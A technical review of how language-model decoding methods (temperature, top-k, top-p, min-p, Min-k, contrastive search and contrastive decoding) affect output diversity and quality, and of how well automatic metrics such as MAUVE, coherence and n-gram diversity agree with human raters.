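How alarming these numbers are depends on the baseline. For scale, Jiang and colleagues report that responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they note that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The models' answers are therefore more alike than their shared prompt explains, but by a factor of two or three, much less than the comparison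 with unrelated prompts suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new responses from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models used a river in 80.5 per cent of responses. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of human writers might also favour it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

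### Why a higher temperature does not restore variety

Raising the temperature widens a narrow distribution, but it also makes unsuitable words more likely. In the five-token example, a temperature of about 3.2 brings the tuned model's probability for "forest" back down to 0.50. It also raises "moon", the least suitable word, to 0.10, twice its probability in the base model. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, so most of the probability removed from the most likely token can end up on them.

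*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) measured how temperature affects precision, the share of generated texts that are plausible as human texts, and recall, the share of human writing that the model's texts cover. Random words would increase entropy but not recall. Lowering the temperature generally raised precision and lowered recall, as expected. When the temperature was raised, recall improved little or not at all and then fell, both on stories by OLMo-1B and on programming problems solved by tuned Llama 3.1 models.

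This happens because errors accumulate, as described earlier. A higher temperature raises the chance of an unacceptable token at every step. It may start more stories in unusual directions, but those that become nonsense do not count as covering human writing. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* found the same problem with OLMo. At a temperature of about 1.9, the entropy of its output roughly matched that of the training text, but less of the output was plausible.

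Verine and colleagues conclude that models need training for recall, after which users can lower the temperature if they want more precision. One of their training objectives raised OLMo-1B's recall on stories from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent and lowered precision only from 81.4 to 81.3. With an instruction-tuned Llama model, the same approach raised recall from 4.4 to 26.9 per cent but cut precision from 83.3 to 57.1, so the trade-off between quality and diversity remained.

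Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that no cutoff can separate suitable tokens from the nonsense that a higher temperature lets in, because models do not reliably rank suitable tokens above unsuitable ones. They forced a model to use each candidate as its next token, completed the text with greedy search, and had another language model judge whether the result was valid. On a story prompt with Qwen3.5-35B, they extended the cutoff as far as the token ranked 80,000th. The share of valid tokens among those kept fell sharply as the cutoff moved past the top few ranks, but valid tokens kept appearing far down the list.

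These losses compound over a text, like the exclusion of human words described earlier. Larger models did only slightly better. The argument applies to every rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens, including top-k, top-p and min-p, but not to methods that change the ranking.

Truncation also adds no variety in tuned diffusion models. In *Denoising Time Matters*, LLaDA-8B-Instruct's responses on NoveltyBench had a semantic diversity of 25.8 under its normal settings, 24.3 with top-p, 23.4 with top-k and 22.3 with min-p. Adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt early in generation raised diversity to 36.0.

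### Keeping high temperatures usable

Temperature does less damage if a method chooses the candidate tokens before applying it. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, built a method that looks for a sharp drop in the sorted logits and cuts there. For each rank i it calculates

drop score = (logit at rank i − logit at rank i + 1) / (i × range),

where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. It keeps every token up to the rank with the highest score. The range is the same at every rank, so it doesn't affect where the cut falls. With logits of 10, 9.8, 9.6 and 6, the drops divided by rank are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.2, so the method keeps three tokens. Dividing all the logits by a temperature leaves the position of the largest drop unchanged.

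Ding and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at temperatures from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Top-nσ, an earlier method, keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest logit.

| Method | Llama-3 8B, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 10 | Qwen3 4B, T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 75.4 | 9.9 | 0 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 0 |
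| Top-p | 76.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Min-p | 75.4 | 28.8 | 0 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 0.5 |
| Top-nσ | 75.4 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

At temperature 1, all five methods score within about two points of one another on both models. Large differences appear only at temperatures few people would choose, and Qwen3 tolerates even a temperature of 3.

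Min-k's results at temperature 10 probably come from keeping very few tokens. Top-k sampling also keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but it kept 20 here and its accuracy fell to zero. Min-k can keep far fewer. In the original five-token example, the largest drop comes right after "forest", so Min-k keeps only that token, although it has just half of the probability. At such a step, Min-k is the same as greedy search, so temperature has no effect.

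For creative writing, a language model judged each method's output against that of greedy search. At temperature 3, Llama-3's text beat greedy search's in 53.6 per cent of comparisons when sampled with Min-k, 51.6 per cent with min-p and none with top-p, so min-p also did well. In 200 comparisons by human raters, Min-k won 75, top-nσ won 67 and 58 were ties, but the difference was not statistically significant. These tests measured accuracy and preference, so they do not show whether ten stories written with Min-k at temperature 10 would differ from one another.

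Kong and Lin instead choose a temperature for each prompt. They trained a small network that takes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal representation of a prompt and places the prompt on five scales, such as rigorous to brainstorming. They set a temperature for each end of a scale in advance, here 0.30 and 1.40, so a prompt three-quarters of the way towards brainstorming gets about 1.13 on this scale. The final temperature is an average over the five scales, weighted towards those that describe the prompt most clearly.

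On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, the method won 30.0 per cent of comparisons against a reference model. Fixed temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 won between 23.4 and 25.7 per cent, and a temperature of 1.5 won 8.6 per cent. In simulated social interactions, the method scored 0.80 for goal completion and the best fixed temperature scored 0.78, but the difference was not statistically significant. On GSM8K, the method did significantly worse than greedy search. The gain on AlpacaEval suggests that temperature still matters in a tuned model, though mostly because the best value varies between prompts. Kong and Lin measured the quality of single responses, not the variety among several.

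### Asking for variety

Users can also ask for different answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt, or instructing the model to be a "producer of unique answers", had little effect on diversity. But when they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for another, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the diversity of the human group. A model can therefore have other answers even when sampling repeatedly produces similar ones.

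Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the responses more varied in meaning, as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good. They present the result as evidence that changes at generation time can work even where one sampling method failed. Researchers disagree about whether min-p increases diversity at all.

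Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. The book attributes the loss of diversity to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text, which preference tuning passes on to the model. The model writes the probabilities as part of its answer, so they may not match the probabilities it would give those jokes when answering normally.

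In one test, most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling seems to come from writing the answers in one list, where the model can avoid repeating earlier answers, rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking a model for all the answers to questions that have many. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8 per cent when asked only for the answers, 84.3 per cent when also asked for probabilities, and 68.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 89.8 per cent against 88.6 per cent without them.

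A list is less practical for long stories, and its later answers may be worse. Other methods keep the responses separate. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one that adds random strings to the prompt as a source of variation. It also proposes training a model to give a different kind of answer in response to each of a set of special tokens.

### Sampling settings in commercial models

Prompting matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer accept custom decoding settings for some of their recent models. In April 2025, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues could still set the temperature to 1 for all the models they studied, although they noted that most providers used lower temperatures or top-p sampling by default.

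This makes it hard to compare decoding methods on these models. A researcher cannot run one model at several temperatures to plot quality against diversity, or compare two methods at equal diversity. Methods that need more than the standard settings are even harder to test. Min-k requires the logits of the whole vocabulary, and Kong and Lin used a Llama model because outside users cannot access the internal representations of ChatGPT and Gemini.

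Comparisons between models also become less certain. If a commercial model gives three distinct answers out of ten and an open model gives five, the cause could be the tuning, the provider's sampling rule or both. Schaeffer and colleagues used temperature 1 and p = 0.9 to match the earlier study, but had to make an exception for a provider.

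## How often do metrics disagree about which method is better?

In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias and colleagues compared 354 combinations of a model and a decoding configuration, using about 1.86 million texts. They found that coherence, diversity and perplexity seldom agree on which combination is better. On Wikipedia prompts, only about one pair of combinations in 830 had a clear winner, meaning that one dominated the other on at least nine prompts out of ten. Some of these wins are doubtful because the losing configuration should have produced exactly the same text.

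### The test

The six models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen 2 (7 billion each), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Falcon 2 (11 billion). Each ran under 59 configurations.

| Method | Settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Width 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 | 6 |
| Contrastive search | k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, each with α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 35 |
| Temperature | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 6 |
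| Top-k | k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 | 7 |
| Top-p | p = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 5 |

The 5,261 prompts came from 2,000 news articles, 1,947 book passages and 1,314 Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection. Six models, each run with 59 configurations on every prompt, produced 1,862,394 continuations of up to 256 tokens. Contrastive search accounts for 59 per cent of them because it has two settings to vary. In about a third of all pairs, both combinations use it.

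Garces Arias and colleagues scored every continuation on coherence, diversity and generation perplexity, treating lower perplexity as better. Coherence and perplexity both measure predictability, so the test has closer to two independent metrics than three.

### Dominance on one prompt

Garces Arias and colleagues apply the dominance rule to each prompt separately, using all three metrics. Suppose a model continues "The old house stood at the edge of the" under three configurations, with these invented scores:

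| | Coherence | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.6 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Top-p sampling | −2.2 | 0.88 | 9 |
| Contrastive search, α = 1 | −3.9 | 0.85 | 49 |

The metrics agree on which method is better for one of the three pairs. Top-p sampling is better than contrastive search on every metric. Beam search has the best coherence and perplexity but the worst diversity, so the metrics disagree when it is compared with either of the other two.

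The rule considers only which score is better, not by how much. If the contrastive-search text had repeated itself slightly less and reached a diversity of 0.89, no pair would have had a winner, because a lead of 0.01 in diversity would have offset a perplexity more than five times as high.

### How many pairs have a clear winner

The 354 combinations form 62,481 distinct pairs. On WikiText, one combination dominated the other on at least 90 per cent of the prompts in only 75 of these pairs, or 0.12 per cent. Counting each pair twice, once for each direction of dominance, would give 124,962 comparisons and halve this share.

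| Domain | Prompts | Pairs with a clear winner | Share of distinct pairs | Comparisons in which A never dominates B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 1,314 | 75 | 0.12% | 30,080 |
| Books | 1,947 | 546 | 0.87% | 27,947 |
| News | 2,000 | 878 | 1.41% | 25,108 |

The metrics may still agree on many prompts for a pair counted in the last column, because B may dominate A even if A never dominates B.

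On WikiText, A dominates B on at least one prompt in the remaining 124,962 − 30,080 = 94,882 comparisons. Since there are only 62,481 pairs, each combination must have dominated the other at least once in at least 94,882 − 62,481 = 32,401 of them, which is more than half. The three metrics can therefore agree on one winner for one prompt and on the opposite winner for another.

### Why a clear winner is so rare

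Method A is a clear winner over method B only if the metrics agree on individual prompts and the result is consistent across prompts. Suppose A beats B on 90 per cent of prompts by each of three metrics taken separately, and the exceptions on one metric are unrelated to those on the others. A then beats B on all three metrics at once for only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 per cent of prompts. To raise that to 90 per cent, A would have to win on each metric for about 96.5 per cent of prompts, or about 95 per cent if coherence and perplexity always agreed.

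Scores also vary a great deal between individual texts. One repetitive loop can bring a text's diversity close to zero, and a sampling method might have avoided the loop with a different random draw. A method that is usually better will therefore lose on some prompts.

One configuration often dominates another on individual prompts, at least when the two are similar. Garces Arias and colleagues compared four contrastive-search settings for Mistral on 1,314 WikiText prompts. On all but one prompt, at least one setting dominated another. The most common pattern, in which α = 0.4 with k = 3 dominated α = 0.4 with k = 20, occurred on 646 prompts (49 per cent), far short of the 90 per cent needed for a clear winner. So we can't conclude from the 75 pairs that the metrics disagree 99.88 per cent of the time. The appendix does not give the average share of prompts on which they disagree.

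A less strict rule compares results over all prompts together. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) does this with expected values. Suppose that on one metric A scores 3 and 5 on two prompts, while B scores 4 and 2. A wins only on the second prompt, but it comes out ahead because its scores as a group (3 and 5) are better than B's (2 and 4).

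### Pairs that should have tied

The appendix to *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* lists the pairs in which one combination dominated the other on every prompt in a domain. It lists nine for WikiText, two for news and two for books. In 12 of these 13 entries, both combinations use the same model and contrastive search with k = 1, and differ only in α.

With k = 1, contrastive search is the same as greedy search whatever the value of α, so two settings that differ only in α should produce identical texts and tie on every metric. Yet Garces Arias and colleagues report that, at k = 1, Mistral with α = 0.2 dominated Mistral with α = 0.8 on all 1,314 WikiText prompts. They use this pair to illustrate dominance in the main text, where the coherence score on the first prompt is higher for α = 0.2. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the scores could differ.

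Rounding errors are an unlikely cause. They can make two runs of the same model choose different tokens when two candidates are almost equally probable, and the texts then diverge. But they should favor the lower and higher α about equally often, and the lower α won on every prompt in all 12 entries.

Garces Arias and colleagues also combined the three metrics into one number and recorded which setting produced the best continuation of each prompt. Contrastive search with α = 0.8 and k = 1 came first on 2,138 of the 5,261 prompts, or 41 per cent, while α = 0.2 and k = 1 came first on only four. These two settings produce the same text, so their results should not differ this much.

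The texts themselves look normal on average. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores for the 2.2 million texts that supplied the 1.86 million in the dominance test. For the five values of α at k = 1, coherence is between −0.78 and −0.75 and diversity is between 9.9 and 10.7 out of 100. Top-k sampling with k = 1, which is also greedy search, scores −0.76 and 10.1. The fault is therefore probably in the scores that the researchers later calculated for each text, or in how they matched those scores to the settings. The records of a separate collection of 300 texts (250 generated and 50 human) have a similar gap, as Garcés Arias could not verify how the stored coherence scores had been calculated.

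This puts the WikiText count in doubt. For each model, five contrastive-search settings and one top-k setting use k = 1, which makes them equivalent to greedy search. These six identical configurations form 15 pairs per model, so 90 pairs across the six models should have tied. That is enough to account for all 75 clear winners, although the appendix lists only nine of them. Removing 90 pairs from each of the other two domains would leave at least 456 clear winners for books (0.7 per cent of all pairs) and 788 for news (1.3 per cent). Clear winners are therefore rare but do exist if the fault affects only the k = 1 settings. If it also affects other settings, the true counts could be higher or lower.

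The totals for all three domains contain a separate error. The appendix reports 2,990 pairs with a clear winner over all 5,261 prompts, but the highest count it gives for any pair is 4,601 prompts, or 87 per cent, so no pair can have reached the 90 per cent needed for a clear winner. The figure of 2,990 also conflicts with the counts for the separate domains, because a pair that reaches 90 per cent overall must reach it in at least one domain, and at most 75 + 546 + 878 = 1,499 pairs do so.

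### The best settings on each metric

Dominance shows that metrics disagree, but not which methods score best on each one. *Decoding Decoded* reports average scores, including MAUVE, over the same six models plus an earlier version of Mistral. For each method, the table gives the setting with the best average score. Diversity and MAUVE run from 0 to 100. The last column uses human text, which has a coherence of −2.74, as a target.

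| Method | Highest coherence | Highest diversity | Highest MAUVE | Coherence closest to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Width 50 (−0.55) | Width 3 (12.8) | Width 3 (25.3) | Width 3 (−0.72) |
| Contrastive search | k = 1 (−0.75) | α = 1.0, k = 50 (88.0) | α = 0.8, k = 3 (74.9) | α = 0.8, k = 5 (−2.56) |
| Temperature | 0.1 (−0.76) | 1.0 (93.3) | 1.0 (91.2) | 0.9 (−2.48) |
| Top-k | k = 1 (−0.76) | k = 50 (79.9) | k = 10 (85.8) | k = 50 (−2.23) |
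| Top-p | p = 0.6 (−1.36) | p = 0.95 (87.6) | p = 0.95 (90.1) | p = 0.95 (−2.21) |

For every method, the setting with the highest coherence differs from the setting with the highest diversity, and the two are nearly always at opposite ends of the tested range. The best setting on either metric therefore depends on the range the researchers tested. If they had tried a temperature of 1.2, it would probably have had the highest diversity.

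MAUVE is highest at a setting between the ends of the range only for contrastive search and top-k. For top-k, the choice of k hardly matters, since k = 10 scores 85.8 and k = 50 scores 85.3. Ancestral sampling (temperature 1.0) scores slightly higher on MAUVE than top-p with p = 0.95. Pillutla and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-2, so the best setting on a single metric can also change with the model.

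The metrics disagree most about contrastive search. Its MAUVE score is only about 24 at the setting with the highest coherence and 11 at the setting with the highest diversity. At α = 1, the method's formula no longer includes the probability, so the method picks whichever of its k candidates is least similar to the earlier text. With k = 20, GPT2-XL continued a passage about an officer named Headlam with "Headless Horsemurdertrud" and a string of invented place names. Such text rarely repeats itself, so it scores high on n-gram diversity, which measures only repetition.

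The examples in *Decoding Decoded* seem to contradict this, but their labels were probably swapped. For a story prompt and a Wikipedia prompt, the text labelled α = 1.0, k = 50 is fluent, while the text labelled α = 0.6, k = 10 is broken and in one case consists of typesetting code. But the average scores and the human rankings both favor α = 0.6, k = 10.

Dominance is much more common when scores are averaged over prompts than in the prompt-by-prompt test, because averaging hides the prompts on which the order reverses. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 has higher average coherence and diversity than 12 of the other 58 configurations, and 11 of those 12 are contrastive search with a large α or k.

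Average scores can also rank generated text above human writing. Adaptive contrastive search, a version that adjusts its settings according to the model's uncertainty, was run only with GPT2-XL, where it reached a coherence of −1.68 and a diversity of 93.9. Human text from the articles and books that supplied the prompts scored −2.74 and 93.3. If higher is better on both metrics, the method ranks above the human text.

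### The settings that human raters preferred

Garces Arias and colleagues also asked five native English speakers to rank 39 continuations of one prompt from each domain by how human-like, fluent and coherent they were. The table shows the settings ranked among the best or worst five in at least one domain.

| Method | Among the best five | Among the worst five |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | Width 20, 50 |
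| Contrastive search | α = 0.4 with k = 10 or 20; α = 0.6 with k = 5 or 10 | α = 0.2 with k = 50; α = 0.8 with k = 10 or 50; α = 1.0 with k = 5 or 50 |
| Adaptive contrastive search | Yes, in all three domains | – |
| Top-k | k = 50 | – |
| Top-p | p = 0.95, in all three domains | – |

The raters' favourite top-p setting also has the highest diversity and the highest MAUVE score, and their favourite top-k setting has the highest diversity. For contrastive search, no setting that scores best on a metric in the earlier table was among the raters' best five. The setting with the highest diversity, α = 1.0 with k = 50, was among the worst on two of the three prompts.

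Temperature 1.0 has the highest MAUVE score of any setting but does not appear in the raters' lists. This may mean little, because 39 texts per prompt cover only a small part of the grid, and the raters may have seen few texts from that method. They also judged only one prompt per domain, so one unusually good or bad sample could greatly change a sampling method's rank. The raters' rejection of contrastive search with a large α and k is more reliable, since it recurs across prompts and the same settings score badly on MAUVE. Wide beams also score badly on MAUVE, but the raters placed them among the worst five only for the news prompt.

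## Which metrics agree with human readers?

No automatic metric agrees reliably with human readers. N-gram diversity correlates moderately well with readers' ratings, at least when repetition is the main fault, while predictability hardly correlates with them. MAUVE has agreed with readers in some comparisons and disagreed in others, and at least one of the disagreements probably comes from calculating the score on too few texts. Readers are an imperfect standard too, since they often disagree with one another and cannot judge variety by reading one text at a time.

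### Contrastive search and contrastive decoding

A clear conflict between MAUVE and human readers appeared in 2022, over two methods with similar names. Contrastive search uses one model and penalises candidate tokens that resemble the earlier text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a method that compares a large model with a small one. It gives each token the score

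log(probability under the large model) − log(probability under the small model)

and uses beam search to find the text with the highest total. Small models repeat themselves and drift more than large ones, so a token that the small model rates too highly is suspect. To keep out nonsense, the method first drops every token with less than a tenth of the highest probability under the large model, which is the same rule as min-p sampling with a base value of 0.1.

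Suppose the large model gives "forest", "town", "village", "cliff" and "moon" the earlier probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the small model gives them 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. All five tokens pass the filter. "Cliff" has the highest score because its probability under the large model is 3.3 times its probability under the small one. "Forest" has the lowest score.

Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two methods using GPT2-XL. Four native speakers read pairs of continuations in random order for 150 prompts and chose the one that a person was more likely to have written, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness. Higher is better in every column of the table. The prompt-similarity column comes from Li and colleagues' paper.

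| Domain | Method | N-gram diversity | MAUVE | Coherence score | Similarity to prompt | Graders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Contrastive decoding | 91.6 | 92.2 | −2.16 | 0.69 | 29.5% |
| News | Contrastive search | 93.7 | 84.1 | −1.39 | 0.62 | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | Contrastive decoding | 88.0 | 91.5 | −2.19 | 0.69 | 33.0% |
| Wikipedia | Contrastive search | 89.4 | 78.0 | −1.56 | 0.59 | 65.0% |
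| Stories | Contrastive decoding | 86.4 | 93.2 | −2.09 | 0.64 | 32.0% |
| Stories | Contrastive search | 93.1 | 84.7 | −1.61 | 0.48 | 67.0% |

The graders chose contrastive search about twice as often in every domain, although its MAUVE score was 8 to 13 points lower. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences, and suggested that the balance between coherence and diversity reflects them better.

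Both research groups had a stake in the result. Su was the lead author of the paper that introduced contrastive search, and Li and colleagues had invented its rival, contrastive decoding. Li and colleagues also reported coherence, measured as the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation, and by that measure contrastive decoding wins in all three domains. They took the measure from Su's first paper on contrastive search. Su and Xu used a later coherence score based on log probability, by which contrastive search wins.

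Li and colleagues used only automatic scores to argue against contrastive search. Their human raters compared contrastive decoding only with top-p and typical sampling. For coherence, the raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p and 6.4 times as often as typical sampling. MAUVE also ranked contrastive decoding above both, so it agreed with readers on two of the three pairs of methods that the two groups had people compare. The log-probability score agreed with readers on all three, but it also ranks greedy search first.

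Truncation may explain part of the conflict. Su and Xu followed Li and colleagues in computing MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of each text, though texts could run to 256. One of Su and Xu's examples of contrastive decoding begins by describing a battle at a ferry crossing and degenerates, mostly in its second half, into a long run of the word "company". A grader who read to the end would reject this text, but most of the repetition would fall outside the tokens used to compute MAUVE.

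The MAUVE ranking also depends on the model. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025) compared contrastive search and contrastive decoding with the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Contrastive search with k = 5 and α = 0.6 had the higher MAUVE score in all three domains, at 80.5 against 79.8 for Wikipedia, 91.5 against 76.2 for news and 87.9 against 72.1 for stories. The higher MAUVE scores for contrastive decoding in 2022 may therefore have been specific to GPT-2 and the OPT models that Li and colleagues tested. *GUARD*'s human evaluators did not compare these two methods.

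### Ratings of 250 texts

Garcés Arias asked whether a metric can be used to distinguish better texts from worse ones, whereas Su and Xu's graders chose between two methods. Qwen2.5-7B continued each of 50 news and Wikipedia prompts once with each of five decoding methods, and two people each rated the overall quality of all 250 texts from 1 to 5.

He measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how a metric ranks the texts with how the ratings rank them. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, "alignment" means how closely the way a score changes through a text matches the way it changes through human texts. Q\*Text is a combined score that rewards moderate values of coherence, diversity and perplexity.

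| Score | Correlation with average rating | 95% interval | With rater A | With rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*Text | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Diversity alignment | 0.54 | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Diversity of the full text | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Coherence alignment | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The coherence score of the full text did even worse than coherence alignment. Its correlation was −0.23 with one rater and −0.05 with the other, so more predictable texts tended to get slightly lower ratings. The likelihood trap could explain this, because if ratings rise and then fall as predictability increases, the rank correlation can be close to zero even though predictability affects ratings.

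The correlation between n-gram diversity and ratings would probably also be weaker in a collection that included samples at temperature 2. None of the five configurations was likely to produce much word salad, so these texts often had too little diversity but rarely too much.

Less repetitive texts tended to get better ratings even among texts from the same decoding method, so repetitive beam-search texts do not by themselves explain the correlation between diversity and ratings. Garcés Arias measured the scores again on the first 64 tokens of each text. Removing the average differences between decoding methods then lowered the correlation for diversity only from 0.39 to 0.34. On the first 128 tokens, it fell from 0.55 to 0.50.

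The ranking of the top three scores is uncertain because their intervals overlap widely. Q\*Text led diversity alignment by 0.08, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Diversity alignment led a simple count of repeated n-grams by only 0.03, also within the margin of error, even though it needs a collection of human texts and far more computation.

Another of his scores measures how typical of human writing the swings in a text's coherence and diversity are. Its correlation was 0.60 on stored measurements that he could not fully verify. With new measurements, the correlation was 0.34 on the first 64 tokens and 0.57 on the first 128.

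The raters agreed only weakly. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.32. Their scores were within one point of each other on 83 per cent of the texts, but that is easy to achieve on a five-point scale. The correlation between the two raters was 0.53. Q\*Text's correlations with them were 0.60 and 0.44, so on average it predicted a rater's scores about as well as the other rater did.

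### MAUVE on small and large samples

Garcés Arias also reported one MAUVE score for each decoding method, and ranking the methods by these scores nearly reverses the raters' order. Top-p sampling had the lowest MAUVE score, although the raters ranked it first among the machine methods. Beam search had the second-highest score, but the raters ranked it last.

However, he calculated each score from only 50 generated and 50 human texts, whereas Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per configuration. The texts he scored also included the prompts and the labels that marked the continuations. Ding and colleagues ran the same model with the same five configurations on far more prompts, so their results can be used to check his. In the table, MAUVE runs from 0 to 100.

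| Configuration | Average rating | MAUVE, 50 texts | MAUVE, 1,314 Wikipedia texts | MAUVE, 2,000 news texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 2.69 | 2.3 | 86.4 | 96.1 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 2.54 | 5.2 | 89.0 | 94.5 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 2.42 | 32.1 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| Contrastive search, k = 10, α = 0.6 | 2.30 | 9.2 | 73.5 | 90.5 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 2.00 | 10.1 | 26.4 | 54.3 |

With 50 texts, the rank correlation between MAUVE and the average ratings is −0.7. With the larger samples, it is 0.6 for Wikipedia and 0.7 for news, and MAUVE ranks contrastive search fourth and beam search last, as the raters did. The negative correlation is therefore probably due to the small sample. It is also based on only five methods, and a random ordering of five would give a correlation of −0.7 or lower about 12 per cent of the time.

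The ratings don't give a reliable order for the top methods either. If one method's ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.14. The 0.69 gap between top-p and beam search is far larger than that, but the 0.15 gap between top-p and top-k is about the same size. The three sampling methods also have similar MAUVE scores in the larger samples. Readers and MAUVE therefore agree about the large differences, but neither gives a firm order for the small ones.

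Sample size is a less likely explanation for Su and Xu's result, because they calculated MAUVE over their whole test sets.

### Errors that the metrics miss

Correlations show how well a metric does on an average collection of texts, but not which faults it fails to detect. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged human texts and checked whether the scores fell. For open-ended text, they used 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, with another 1,000 as the human reference for MAUVE.

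One test replaced ten consecutive tokens in each paragraph with random tokens. The table shows MAUVE scores computed with embeddings from GPT-2 (the default) and RoBERTa.

| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

When MAUVE uses GPT-2 to turn texts into vectors, ten random tokens at the end of a paragraph reduce the score almost to zero, but ten at the start hardly change it. This happens because the vector is the model's internal representation of the last token. GPT-2 mostly attends to the tokens just before the current one, so the vector holds little information about the beginning of the text. RoBERTa, by contrast, attends to important tokens anywhere in the text.

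This seems to conflict with Pillutla and colleagues' finding that replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa barely changes MAUVE's rankings. But they ranked ordinary decoding methods and models, whose faults usually continue to the end of the text. The default GPT-2 embedding is riskier for a method that produces faults early and then recovers.

He et al. also swapped sentences within each paragraph, which breaks the order of events or the argument. MAUVE did not reliably penalise this when it used GPT-2 or RoBERTa. It did when it used ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that another model has substituted. The ELECTRA version also agreed best with human judgments in a separate check, but it penalised some minor errors, such as missing articles, more heavily than other metrics did.

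Perplexity has a different weakness, which is that nonsense can score better than human writing if lower is better. He et al. collected the most common four-token sequences in Wikipedia text and strung them together at random. GPT-2 Large gave the human paragraphs a perplexity of 25.6, strings built from the 100 most common sequences 18.2, and strings built from the ten most common 4.5. Counting repeated four-token sequences does separate the nonsense from the human text. The share of repeats was 2 per cent in the human paragraphs, 12 per cent in the strings built from 100 sequences, and 54 per cent in those built from ten.

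Probability-based scores can also favour text from a model related to the scoring model. He et al. trained three sizes of GPT-2 to write Wikipedia text and scored the results with several models. Under the original GPT-2 Small, the trained small model's text had a perplexity of 21.1 and the large model's text 24.4, where lower is better. Under OPT, the usual scoring model for the coherence score, the order reversed, with 24.2 for the small model's text and 17.2 for the large one's. This bias matters most in comparisons between models, because when all the texts come from one model, it favours every decoding method to some extent.

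These tests involved no human readers, except in the separate check. He et al. assumed that damaged text is worse. That assumption is safe for random tokens and swapped sentences, but the tests do not show how often such faults occur in real output.

### Variety that single readings hide

Even careful readers who agreed perfectly could miss an important fault. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives the example of a model that copies sentences from its training data. Readers would give each sentence a good rating, although the model cannot write anything new.

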